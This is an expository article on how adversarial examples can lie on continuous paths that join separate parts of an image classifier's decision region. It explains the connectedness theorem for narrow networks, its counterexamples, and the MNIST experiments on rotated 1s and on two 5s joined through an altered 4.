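# Adversarial examples as paths that connect separate regions of an image classifier

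## What does it mean for an adversarial example to link two regions?

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that are set by training on labelled examples. Such a network returns a label for every possible image, even one that looks like noise, so it divides the space of all images into regions, one for each label. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person still sees the original content. Researchers mostly study these images as local errors, close to an image that the network labels correctly. They are also relevant to the large-scale shape of the regions, because a mislabelled image can lie on a continuous path between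 two groups of images that ought to be separate.

### Images, confidence and decision regions

A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 brightness values. Listed in a fixed order, these values are the coordinates of a point in a space of 784 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Colour images need three values per pixel. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, give 3,072 dimensions for the small pictures in CIFAR-100 and 150,528 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A path through such a space changes one image continuously into another. The simplest path from image a to image b is the straight line (1 − t)a + tb, with t running from 0 to 1. On a screen it looks like a cross-fade, and at t = 1/2 every pixel is the average of the corresponding pixels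 in a and b.

For each class the last layer of the network computes a number, the logit, and the class with the largest logit supplies the label. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into positive numbers that add up to one:

confidence in class j = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence in the leading class is about 0.88; with logits of 5 and 0, it is about 0.99. These confidences need not match the probability that the label is correct, especially on inputs unlike the training images. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) defines the decision region of a class as the set of all inputs where its logit exceeds every other. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest logits are equal, and it has one dimension fewer than the input space.

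Some adversarial examples lie just across that boundary from a natural image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, take the adversarial perturbation of an image to be the shortest step that changes its label. Finding the shortest step exactly is hard, so attackers use approximations. The one that matters most for linking is the one-step targeted attack, which pushes an image x towards a class chosen in advance. In the form that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give, the new image is

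x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, target))

J is the training loss for the target class, which for these networks is minus the logarithm of the confidence in that class. Its gradient ∇J gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the same small amount ε, darker where brightness raises the loss and brighter where brightness lowers it. To a first approximation, the loss falls by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Each pixel contributes little to this sum, but an image has hundreds or many thousands of pixels, so a change too small to notice can still change the label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the attack as a single step of gradient descent inside a box around x in which no pixel may move further than ε.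 The same review illustrates the untargeted form with a photograph of a panda that the network labels "gibbon".

The formula uses the slope at a single point, so it can fail to change the label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore call the result a candidate adversarial image until someone has checked its label. On ImageNet, the untargeted form, which raises the loss for the true class, produced errors on roughly 63 to 69 per cent of candidates for ε between 2 and 32 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Taking many small steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability produced a wrong label in more than 99 per cent of cases. To form a link, the altered image must receive the label of the particular class whose groups the path is to join, not just any wrong label.

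### Connected, star-shaped and convex

Nguyen and colleagues call a set "connected" if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path that stays in the set. Topologists call this path-connected and use "connected" for a slightly weaker property, as Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) point out in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*. The two properties are equivalent for decision regions because these regions are defined by strict inequalities between continuous functions. This makes them open sets, in which every point has some room around it, and the two properties coincide for open sets.

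Two properties stricter than connectedness concern straight lines. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) calls a set convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set, and star-like, or star-shaped, if it contains at least one point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside. A disc is convex. A plus sign is star-shaped because the straight line from its centre to any other point stays inside, but it is not convex because the line between the tips of two neighbouring arms leaves the shape. A ring is connected because a path along it joins any two of its points, but it is not star-shaped because the straight line from any point to the opposite side crosses the hole. Two discs that do not touch form a set that is not connected.

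### Blue, red, blue

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label under the true data distribution, and no classifier has a lower error rate. The region it assigns to a class can be disconnected. Suppose that inputs are points on a line, that class red fills the stretch from −1 to 1, and that class blue fills the stretches from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The classes do not overlap, so the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no errors, and its blue region has two pieces. Every continuous path along the line from −1.5 to 1.5 passes through 0, which is red, so any classifier that labels all the data correctly must keep the two pieces separate.

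Nguyen and colleagues place the same arrangement in the plane. They add a second coordinate that runs from −1/2 to 1/2 and carries no information about the class, so the data form a strip of three blocks, blue, red and blue. The network labels the whole plane, including the areas above and below the strip, where there are no data. A network could follow the true rule up to a height of 0.6 and label everything higher as blue. It would make no mistakes on inputs from the distribution. Yet it would label as blue every point on a path that climbs from (−1.5, 0) to a height of 1, crosses to the other side and descends to (1.5, 0).

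A linking path stays inside one decision region of the network and joins two groups of inputs that the true labelling keeps apart. If the true class depends only on the first coordinate, the middle of the path lies in red territory, so a person would call the input (0, 1) red even though the network labels it blue. In image space, the second coordinate stands for the many pixel changes that hardly affect what a person sees. A 2018 experiment used the tilt of a handwritten 1 as the first coordinate. Extra dimensions make links easier to form because a barrier has to be much larger. A single red point can separate two blue groups on a line, but in a space of 784 dimensions, the other classes must form an unbroken wall of 783 dimensions to separate them. A theorem shows that some narrow networks cannot form such a wall.

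An adversarial example can link two regions by lying on a path between them. In the imagined network, moving a red input at (0, 0.5) up by just over 0.1 changes its label to blue and puts it in the corridor between the two blue blocks. However, adversarial examples can exist without such a link. The network could instead have a blue pocket above the red block that touches neither blue block. Red inputs near the pocket would be just as easy to attack, but no blue path would lead out of it.

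Along a linking path, the true label changes from blue to red and back to blue while the network's label stays the same, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation changes only the network's label. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the two kinds of change as complementary. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a small-scale case of a change in the true label alone, in which altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 but some models still label it 3. The paper defines the true labelling as a labelling oracle, a function that assigns each input the class that people would assign, or a garbage mark if no class fits. Linking paths require the garbage mark because a cross-fade between two digits often resembles neither.

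The definition is harder to apply to real classes because nobody has a complete oracle for them. Two photographs of pumas may well be connected by a continuous series of images that all actually show pumas. In that case, a path between them inside the network's puma region would not link separate regions or reveal an error. The evidence for a link is much stronger when some image on the path clearly shows another class.

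### Four claims about a path

A statement that a network "connects" two images may mean any of the following:

- a path exists, so that both images lie in the same connected piece of one decision region;
- the path is straight, or consists of a few straight segments;
- the confidence in the class stays high along the whole path;
- the path passes close to natural images.

A path can be any continuous curve, with any number of turns, so the existence of a path implies nothing about how straight it is. In the imagined network, the direct line from (−1.5, 0) to (1.5, 0) runs through the red block. A path with a single turn halfway across has to rise to more than 1.8, because it must already be at a height of 0.6 when it passes above the edge of the red block. That puts the turning point at least 1.3 away from any red input in the data. A path with two turns can follow the strip at a height of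 0.61. In this example the straighter path goes further from the data, so a finding about straightness cannot replace a finding about distance from the data, or the reverse.

A straight path that fails to connect two regions does not show that they are disconnected. The line between opposite points of a ring leaves the ring, even though the ring is connected. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, point out that two points can be connected in three dimensions but disconnected in a flat slice through them, and a straight line is an even thinner slice. Fawzi and colleagues show a case from ImageNet in which the line between two images of one predicted class crosses four other regions, while a bent path between the same images stays inside the region of that class. Finding one such path shows that two inputs are connected, although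 researchers check labels at only a finite number of points along it. Showing that two inputs are disconnected would require ruling out every path, which no search can do.

Confidence can fall along a path without changing the label, because a label requires only that one class score higher than the rest. With a thousand classes, a confidence slightly above 0.001 can be enough. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore work with superlevel sets, where the superlevel set for a class and a value p contains all inputs whose confidence in that class is at least p. A decision region can be connected while its superlevel set for p = 0.9 is split into separate parts, because every path between those parts passes through inputs with lower confidence. If confidence in a class never drops below some value greater than one half along a path, no other class can take the lead and the label cannot change.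 As with labels, confidence may drop on the straight line between two inputs but stay high on another path. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, blended two photographs of jackfruit and found a loss barrier, a stretch on which the loss for that class rose and confidence fell. They then adjusted the blend at the peak, with changes no larger than 1 to 5 per cent of its brightest pixel value. The path through the adjusted image had low loss nearly everywhere, and the small rises that remained stayed below the threshold they had set.

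The least secure inference from a connection between two regions is that the path stays close to natural images. Swaminathan and Akgün treat closeness as a separate question. A boundary can run very near natural images while the region behind it remains connected, and the inputs in their constructions need not resemble photographs or stay within the permitted range of pixel values. Beise and colleagues show that a region can be connected in the whole plane but split into separate pieces inside a bounded square of permitted inputs, so that every path between the pieces leaves the square. For images, such a path would pass through arrays with negative brightness or values above the maximum, which no picture file can hold. Straight segments between valid images avoid this, since an average of permitted values is also permitted, but they can still pass through inputs that no camera would record.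 A waypoint made by slightly perturbing a photograph is close to a natural image, but the input halfway along the segment leading to it is a blend of two images, like a double exposure.

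## When is a network forced to join regions that should be separate?

Some fairly narrow networks cannot keep separate groups of one class apart. Nguyen and colleagues proved in 2018 that if no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, and the activation function resembles leaky ReLU, every decision region is connected for all but exceptional choices of weights. If a class truly consists of separate groups and such a network labels members of each group correctly, its decision region for that class must contain paths between the groups.

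### The theorem

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. The width of a layer is the number of values that it produces. An input of d values has width d, and the hidden layers between input and output have widths n₁, n₂ and so on. Each hidden layer turns the list of values y that it receives into

σ(Wy + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The output layer computes one more weighted sum, without an activation, to produce the logits.

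The theorem has three conditions:

- The network is pyramidal, which means that d ≥ n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ … up to the last hidden layer.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank. In a pyramidal network, this means that no unit's weights are a combination of the weights of other units in the same layer.
- The activation is continuous, is strictly increasing and takes every real value.

Under these conditions, the decision region of every class is connected. Leaky ReLU, max(t, at) with a between 0 and 1, meets the condition on the activation. Plain ReLU, max(t, 0), does not, because it is flat for negative t and never returns a negative number.

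The theorem holds whether or not the weights came from training, and for any number of classes. The layers can also be convolutional, because a convolution is still a weighted sum, with the same few weights applied at every position in an image. But the width of a convolutional layer is the total number of values it produces. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a layer with 32 filters that keeps the resolution turns 784 values into 25,088, so the theorem doesn't apply to a network that starts with such a layer, and the network's regions may be connected or disconnected.

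### From the last hidden layer back to the image

The proof starts at the output and works backwards. Let y be the list of values in the last hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant, so class j scores higher than class k exactly when

(wⱼ − wₖ) · y > cₖ − cⱼ

where w and c are the output weights and biases of the two classes. This inequality describes everything on one side of a flat surface. The class supplies the label where it beats every rival, and an intersection of such half-spaces is convex. In the last hidden layer, therefore, the straight line between any two points of a class stays in that class.

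The next step is to undo the activation. Since σ is strictly increasing and takes every real value, it has an inverse defined on all real numbers, and that inverse is continuous. For leaky ReLU with a = 0.1, the inverse leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by ten. Applying the inverse to every point of a continuous path gives another continuous path. The inverse can bend straight lines, so the set may no longer be convex, but it is still connected.

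It remains to undo the weighted sum u = Wx + b. If W has full rank and the layer is no wider than its input, every u comes from at least one x. Usually many different x give the same u, and they differ by elements of the kernel, which is the set of all changes k with Wk = 0. A layer that reduces 784 values to 200 has a kernel of 584 dimensions, and moving the input in any of these directions has no effect on the rest of the network. Suppose that u(t) is a path in the layer's output and that x and x′ are the inputs to join at its two ends. Then a path between them is

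x(t) = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(u(t) − b) + (1 − t)k + tk′

The first term is the shortest input that produces u(t), while k and k′ are the parts of x and x′ that lie in the kernel. The formula gives a continuous path from x to x′ along which the layer's output is u(t). Nguyen and colleagues argue more abstractly that the inverse image is connected because it is the sum of a connected set and the kernel, which is also connected. Repeating the two inverse steps for each hidden layer leads back to the image.

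The same argument also applies to confidence. The confidence in class j is at least p exactly when the sum of exp(zₖ − zⱼ) over all classes k is at most 1/p. Each term is a convex function of y, so the set where confidence is at least p, like the decision region, is convex in the last hidden layer and connected in the input space. Any two inputs with the same label therefore have a path between them on which confidence in that label never falls below the lower of their two confidences. The proof doesn't limit the length of this path. If a layer has very small weights in some direction, inverting it can stretch the path greatly.

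### Activations with a limited range

Several common activations are strictly increasing but don't reach every real value. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), stays between 0 and 1. ELU equals t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 for negative t, so it stays above −1. With these activations, the values in a hidden layer fill only a box, so a path that leaves the box passes through points that no input produces.

The box causes no problem when there is only one hidden layer, because both the box and the part of the last hidden layer that belongs to a class are convex. Their intersection is therefore convex too, so the straight line between any two points in it stays inside the box, and the rest of the proof goes through. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove a second theorem, that a network with one hidden layer has connected regions if the layer has full rank and is no wider than the input, and the activation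 is continuous and strictly increasing. With more hidden layers, the set is already bent when it meets the box of an earlier layer. The box can then cut it into pieces, much as cutting off the curved end of a horseshoe leaves two separate arms. Nguyen and colleagues left open whether deeper networks with sigmoid or ELU must have connected regions.

The same result holds for ReLU with one hidden layer, even though ReLU has no inverse. Le and Phung (2019), in *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?*, use the fact that ReLU replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Gradually raising a point's negative entries to zero therefore changes neither the output of ReLU nor the label. Any two points of a class can be connected by first raising their negative entries to zero and then following the straight line between the resulting points, along which ReLU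 changes nothing.

This fails with two hidden layers of ReLU units. Nguyen and colleagues give a network with two inputs, two units in each hidden layer and full-rank weights. Its first hidden layer computes a = max(x₁, 0) and b = max(x₂, 0), and its second computes

p = max((a + b + √2 − 1)/√2, 0) and q = max((b − a − 3)/√2, 0)

The logits are 1 − p for the first class and −3q for the second. On the horizontal line x₂ = 2.5, q is zero and the second class leads by at least 1.06. But the first class wins on both sides of this line, by about 0.71 at (0, 0) and by about 1.41 at (0, 5). Any continuous path between these points crosses the line, so the region of the first class is disconnected. One piece contains the points where x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are all below 1. The other is a wedge where x₂ is above both 4 and 2x₁ + 4.

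ReLU breaks the condition on the activation in two ways: it has a flat stretch, and it never outputs a negative number. The flat stretch is harmless. Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020), in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, prove that the inputs an activation maps into an open, connected set also form a connected set if the activation never decreases and takes every real value, even if it is flat in places. They cut a path in the open set into short steps, choose one input of the activation for each step, and join these inputs with straight segments. Along each segment, every coordinate of the output stays between its values at the two ends, so the outputs stay close to the original path.

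The deciding factor is the missing values, as an adapted version of the ReLU example shows. Softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), is strictly increasing and always positive. Multiplying its input by a large number β and dividing its output by β gives a function that differs from ReLU by at most log(2)/β, and the network's weights can absorb both factors without losing rank. For large enough β, the network still assigns the whole line x₂ = 2.5 to the second class and the points (0, 0) and (0, 5) to the first. The same substitution works for ELU, with an error of at most 1/β. A pyramidal network with two hidden layers of softplus or ELU units can therefore have disconnected regions, which answers the open question for these two activations, but not for the sigmoid.

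### Layers that widen

*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* sometimes summarises its pyramidal condition as no layer being wider than the input. Its own counterexample shows that this is not enough. The network has two inputs, a hidden layer with one unit, a hidden layer with two units, and two outputs. All its weight matrices have full rank, and the activation is leaky ReLU with a = 0.5. The single unit computes t = σ(x₁ + x₂), the next layer computes σ(t) and σ(−t), and the first class wins when

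σ(t) + σ(−t) > 1

If the sum s = x₁ + x₂ is positive, then t = s and the left side is s − s/2 = s/2, which exceeds 1 when s is above 2. If s is negative, then t = s/2 and the left side is s/4 − s/2 = −s/4, which exceeds 1 when s is below −4. The region of the first class is thus the set where x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4, which is two half-planes with a band of the second class between them. (The paper prints "and" instead of "or", but no point satisfies both conditions.)

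The argument fails at the step that undoes the layer widening from one unit to two. This layer sends the number t to the point (t, −t), so its outputs fill only a line in the plane. Before the activation, the first class occupies a connected region of the plane, but the region bends around the origin and the line crosses it twice. Any path within that region from one crossing to the other leaves the line, and points off the line correspond to no input.

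A single hidden layer can also separate regions if it is wider than the input, and one extra unit is enough. Take leaky ReLU with a = 0.1 and the following logits:

blue: σ(x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₁ − 1)

red: −0.11

For x₁ between −1 and 1, the blue logit is exactly −0.2, so the network predicts red. Outside this interval, the blue logit rises by 0.9 for every unit of distance and exceeds the red logit once x₁ is more than 1.1 from zero. The blue region therefore consists of two separate half-spaces. These logits use two hidden units. If the input has d coordinates, we can add a unit for each of x₂, …, x_d and give it zero weight in the output. The layer then has d + 1 units and its weight matrix has full rank, but the blue region is still disconnected.

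Trained networks behave similarly in two dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues generated data on a square in which the blue class had separate parts, and trained networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units for 1,000 passes through the data. The weight matrices had full rank in every run. With two hidden units, the network learned little more than a straight border between the classes, and the blue region was connected. With three, a network could produce separate blue regions, and more units made this easier. The theorem explains why two units could not produce separate regions. It does not rule them out for three units, and the experiment shows that ordinary training can find them.

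### A connection far away from the data

The blue and red logits above also show why the theorem needs full rank. In two dimensions, without the extra unit for x₂, the layer has two units, no more than the input dimension, but their weights, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), are multiples of each other. The network ignores x₂, so blue occupies two separate half-planes, where x₁ is above 1.1 or below −1.1. This is essentially the counterexample that Nguyen and colleagues give for the blue, red and blue strip. In their version, the red logit is −0.2 when a = 0.1, which ties with blue over the whole red block, so red needs a slightly higher logit to win there.

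They consider exact loss of rank very unlikely in practice. Matrices without full rank form a set of measure zero, so a matrix with continuously distributed random entries has full rank with probability one. Random choice of training examples, noise in the training procedure and early stopping also disturb the weights. When they trained a network on the strip data, its weights had full rank and its blue region was connected.

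But weights can come very close to losing rank. Training has little reason to make a unit sensitive to x₂ if x₂ carries no information about the class. Suppose that each unit responds to x₂ with a weight of 0.01:

h₁ = σ(x₁ + 0.01x₂ − 1)

h₂ = σ(−x₁ + 0.01x₂ − 1)

The blue logit is h₁ + h₂, the red logit is still −0.11, and a is still 0.1. The two rows of weights, (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), are no longer multiples of each other, so the theorem applies. The red data have x₁ between −1 and 1, and the blue data have |x₁| between 1.2 and 2. Both have x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5.

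The network classifies all of these data correctly. The blue logit is the same for x₁ and −x₁, so we only need to check positive x₁. Near the data, the sum inside h₂ is then always negative. Where the sum inside h₁ is also negative, the blue logit is 0.002x₂ − 0.2. Where the sum inside h₁ is positive, the blue logit is 0.9x₁ + 0.011x₂ − 1.1. Over the red data, the blue logit is highest at (1, 0.5), where it is −0.1945, so the network classifies all the red data as red. Over the blue data, it is lowest at (1.2, −0.5), where it is −0.0255, so the network classifies all the blue data as blue.

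By the theorem, the two blue blocks must be connected. Directly above the origin, the network outputs blue only when 0.002x₂ − 0.2 exceeds −0.11, so x₂ must be above 45. This is ninety times as far from the middle of the strip as any of the data. If ε replaces the weight of 0.01, the height becomes 0.45/ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches 0, and the connection disappears only in the low-rank case, ε = 0.

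The path that runs in straight lines from (−1.5, 0) to (−1.5, 50) to (1.5, 50) to (1.5, 0) is blue throughout. On the way up, the blue logit is 0.25 + 0.011x₂, so it rises from 0.25 to 0.80. On the way across, it falls to −0.10 at x₁ = −0.5, stays there until x₁ = 0.5 and then rises back to 0.80. On the way down, it falls back to 0.25. At (0, 50), blue leads by 0.01, which gives it a confidence of 0.5025.

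A more confident path follows from the proof, but it goes further from the data. At (−1.5, 0), the hidden values (h₁, h₂) are (−0.25, 0.5), and at (1.5, 0) they are (0.5, −0.25). On the straight line between these hidden values, h₁ + h₂ is always 0.25, so the confidence in blue does not change. Undoing the activation and the weights turns this line into three straight segments in the input space, from (−1.5, 0) to (−0.125, 112.5), then to (0.125, 112.5), then to (1.5, 0).

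Confidence at the endpoints is only 0.59 in this network, but multiplying all the output weights and biases by 20 raises it above 0.999 without changing any label. Confidence on the lower path then falls to 0.55 at x₂ = 50, while on the upper path it stays above 0.999. So the theorem does not guarantee that any path stays near the data, or that confidence is high along every path that keeps the label. It also does not directly determine how easy a red input is to attack, because the nearest blue input to (0, 0) is about 1.1 away, as it would be if the blue blocks were separate. How far a connecting path strays from the data depends on the network's weights. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Nguyen and colleagues found a path that passes through a slightly altered image.

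The connection in the worked example disappears if x₂ cannot exceed 45. Beise and colleagues use a square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, and a connecting path has to go much less far outside it than in the worked example. In a network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units, one class occupies two triangles, one in the lower left corner of the square and one in the upper left. Working out the inequalities shows that the triangles meet only where x₁ is below −1.25.

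### Narrow networks in general

The link between width and separate regions predates these activations. Early networks often used threshold units, which return 1 if their weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. People had observed that such networks with one hidden layer formed regions that were convex, or at least connected. *Partitioning capabilities of two-layer neural networks* (Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz, 1991) showed that these networks can also form disconnected regions, and explained how. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this work, which began with a 1989 conference paper, established that the first layer needs d + 1 units to form disconnected regions.

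For two classes, picturing a cube makes this number plausible. Each threshold unit cuts the input space along a flat surface. If n units have independent weights and n is at most d, the cuts produce 2ⁿ cells, one for each combination of zeros and ones. The cells correspond to the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and cells that share a wall correspond to corners that share an edge. The output unit assigns a class to all corners on one side of a flat surface, and any two of those corners are connected by a path of edges that stays on that side. With d + 1 units, some combinations have no cell, and a missing cell can break the path. In one dimension, let one unit test whether x is above 1 and another whether x is below −1, and label x blue if either returns 1. The only blue path between the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) goes through (1, 1), which has no cell because no number is both above 1 and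 below −1, so the two blue regions are separate.

A weaker conclusion than connectedness holds for a larger family of narrow networks. Beise and colleagues prove that if no layer, including the output layer, is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region extends to infinity. Their theorem covers ReLU as well as continuous, strictly monotonic activations, and it requires neither a pyramidal shape nor full rank. The two counterexamples above with disconnected regions, the ReLU network and the one that narrows to a single unit, both satisfy its conditions, and all their pieces are unbounded. The theorem holds because, with at most d classes, fewer than d flat surfaces border the part of the last hidden layer's space that belongs to a class, too few to enclose a bounded space. In the plane, for instance, it takes at least three straight lines to enclose an area. Each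 piece of a class's region in such a network therefore extends beyond any box drawn around the data, so other classes cannot completely surround it.

To test this, they trained ReLU networks to tell the points on an inner sphere from those on a larger sphere with the same centre. In a network no wider than its input, the region that contains the inner sphere is unbounded, so it must cross the outer sphere and the network must misclassify some points. They tried input dimensions d = 2, 3, 8 and 20, networks with 1, 2 or 10 layers, and widths of d and d + 1, with 100 training runs for each combination. No network of width d classified all test points correctly. A correct solution is possible at width d + 1, and some networks of that width classified every test point correctly, but in 8 and 20 dimensions all 100 runs failed in some settings.

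A similar restriction applies to confidence. Beise and Dias Da Cruz consider networks with a single output, no layer wider than the input, and a continuous activation that never decreases. On any bounded set of inputs, the output reaches its highest and lowest values on the edge of the set. In a classifier with two classes, the difference between the logits can be treated as a single output, so confidence in a class cannot peak at a group of training images and fall away on every side. In the worked example, red leads by 0.09 at the centre of its data, but by 0.29 at (0, −100), where there are no data.

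These restrictions did not stop narrow networks from fitting standard image collections. Beise and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers of equal width on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on similar collections of clothing pictures and handwritten letters. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images at widths far below the number of pixels. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network can keep separate groups apart. In the worked example, two hidden units fit all the data and still join the blue blocks. A finite set of images leaves ample room for links between regions to pass around the images. The spheres were harder because the training points covered the outer sphere densely and left no gap for an unbounded region to pass through. Beise and colleagues suggest that the relevant dimension for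 real images might be their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the images vary, which is much smaller than the number of pixels. They leave open whether a width limit based on that number would hold.

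## What did the experiments on handwritten digits show?

Nguyen and colleagues followed their theorem with two experiments on MNIST. For the first, they made a set of images that differ only in tilt and trained a network just narrow enough for the theorem to apply. For the second, they trained a network on all ten digits. In both experiments, they found a path between two images of one class that turns at an adversarial example from another class. Confidence stayed at 0.99 at every displayed point of the first path but fell to 0.45 on the second.

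### A single 1, rotated

Nguyen and colleagues made all the training images in the first experiment by rotating one handwritten 1. They used angles between −5 and 5 degrees for the 2,000 images in the red class, and angles from −20 to −15 degrees and from 15 to 20 degrees for the 2,000 images in the blue class. This is the strip of blue, red and blue again, with tilt determining the class. As the angle grows from −20 to 20 degrees, the image moves along a curve through the 784-dimensional pixel space, from one blue group through the red group to the other blue group.

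The network has one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units, with a = 0.1. This equals the number of pixels and is the largest number of units the theorem allows. After training, the weight matrices had full rank, so the theorem applies and the blue region must be connected. The network also labels every training image correctly, so the connection has to go around the red ones.

To find such a connection, Nguyen and colleagues chose a source image from the blue group that tilts one way and a target image from the group that tilts the other way. They then used the one-step targeted attack of Kurakin and colleagues to alter an image from the red class slightly so that the network labels it blue. The path goes straight from the source to this adversarial image, then straight to the target. On the first segment, the tilted 1 fades out while the adversarial image, a nearly upright 1 with its perturbation,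 fades in. On the second, the upright 1 fades into a 1 that tilts in the opposite direction.

Nguyen and colleagues divided each segment into 10,000 equal parts to check the labels, and report that the network classified every intermediate image as blue. Their figure shows 21 images, spaced a tenth of a segment apart, each with a confidence of 0.99. They add that the intermediate images look very much like members of the red class, so they could also count as adversarial examples.

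The theorem already implied that once the attack had produced an image labelled blue, some blue path had to connect that image to both groups, because the whole blue region is in one piece, but it did not imply that two straight segments would be enough. Le and Phung prove that an open set is path-connected exactly when finitely many straight segments inside the set can join any two of its points. Their proof covers a curved path with overlapping balls that lie inside the set. The straight line between the centres of two overlapping balls stays inside those balls, so the centres can serve as turning points. A winding path through a thin region may need many balls, and the proof gives no upper bound on their number.

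The theorem also allowed the path to go far from any image, as in the worked example, but in the digit network the path turns very close to a red image. It also stays within the permitted range of pixel values if the waypoint does, which the theorem does not guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues do not give the size of the step ε or indicate that they restricted the waypoint to valid values. The attack can push a black background pixel slightly below zero, so the waypoint may lie just outside the range.

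### Two 5s joined through a 4

The second network has 200 hidden leaky ReLU units and ten outputs, and also reached zero training error. The source and the target are two different-looking images of a 5. The waypoint is an image of a 4 that Nguyen and colleagues altered so that the network labels it 5. The printed confidences in class 5 are as follows, where position 0 is the start of a segment and position 1 is its end.

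| Position | Source 5 to adversarial 4 | Adversarial 4 to target 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Nguyen and colleagues write that the network classifies every image along this path as a 5 with high confidence. This is a fair description of the first segment, but on the second the confidence drops to 0.45. That is too low to guarantee the label, because another class could have the remaining 0.55. For the label to be 5, the strongest other class must have less than 0.45, so the remaining eight must together have more than 0.10. This is possible, and Nguyen and colleagues report that the label is 5, but they do not print the confidences of the other classes. At the neighbouring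 positions, 0.1 and 0.3, the confidence is above one half, so the label must be 5.

The dip in confidence is specific to this path. If the network's weights have full rank, which is almost certain, the version of the theorem for confidence guarantees another path between the same two 5s on which the confidence never falls below the lower of the two end values, about 0.99. The proof also gives a way to compute that path, but the path might not stay close to a 4 or within the range of valid images.

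The confidence also changes differently on the two segments near the waypoint. One tenth of the way from the adversarial 4 to the source, it rises from 0.82 to 0.89, but one tenth of the way to the target, it falls to 0.55. Both blends weaken the perturbation by a tenth, so the difference must come from the two 5s. With another target, the confidence might not have dipped, or it might have dipped enough to change the label, and one path is not enough to tell which of these is typical.

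As with the two pumas, it is unclear whether the two 5s lie in separate regions under the true labelling. The path is still evidence of an error, because it passes through an image that shows a 4.

### How to check every point on a segment

Nguyen and colleagues tested each segment at a finite number of points, so in principle the label could change and change back between neighbouring points. For these networks, the logits have a simple form along a segment, so a slightly different test would rule this out.

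Let u(t) be the weighted sum that a hidden unit computes, including its bias, at position t on the segment. Since the image changes at a constant rate from one end to the other, so does the sum:

u(t) = u(0) + t · (u(1) − u(0))

Leaky ReLU has slope 1 for positive sums and slope a for negative ones. The output of the unit is therefore a straight line in t, except for a possible kink where the sum passes through zero, at

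t = u(0) / (u(0) − u(1))

Each unit has at most one such kink between t = 0 and t = 1. Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant, and so is the difference between two logits. That difference is therefore piecewise linear in t, with at most 784 kinks in the first network and 200 in the second.

A straight piece takes its lowest value at one of its ends, so if blue leads red at both ends of the segment and at every kink, it leads everywhere in between. The test needs at most 786 points per segment in the first network and at most 202 in the second, where each point requires nine comparisons, one between 5 and each other digit. Both numbers are far below the roughly 10,000 points that Nguyen and colleagues checked. The answer would also be exact, apart from rounding errors.

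Evaluating the network at the same points also gives the lowest confidence. Between consecutive kinks the logits are linear in t, so the reciprocal of the confidence is convex there, for the same reason as in the last hidden layer. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends, so the confidence is lowest at a kink or at an end of the segment. For the second network, this would give the true minimum in place of the printed 0.45, which is the value at one of the displayed positions.

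The original check is already strong evidence that the label doesn't change. Between two neighbouring test points with no kink between them, the lead changes linearly and is positive at both ends, so the label can't change there. On each segment, this rules out a change of label in at least 9,216 of the 10,000 gaps in the first network and at least 9,800 in the second. The remaining gaps are very short. In the two-class network, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a lead of about 4.6. To lose and regain that lead within one gap, the difference between the logits would have to change at a rate of more than 90,000 per segment length. A missed change of label is more plausible near the dip in the second network, where the lead over the strongest rival may be small.

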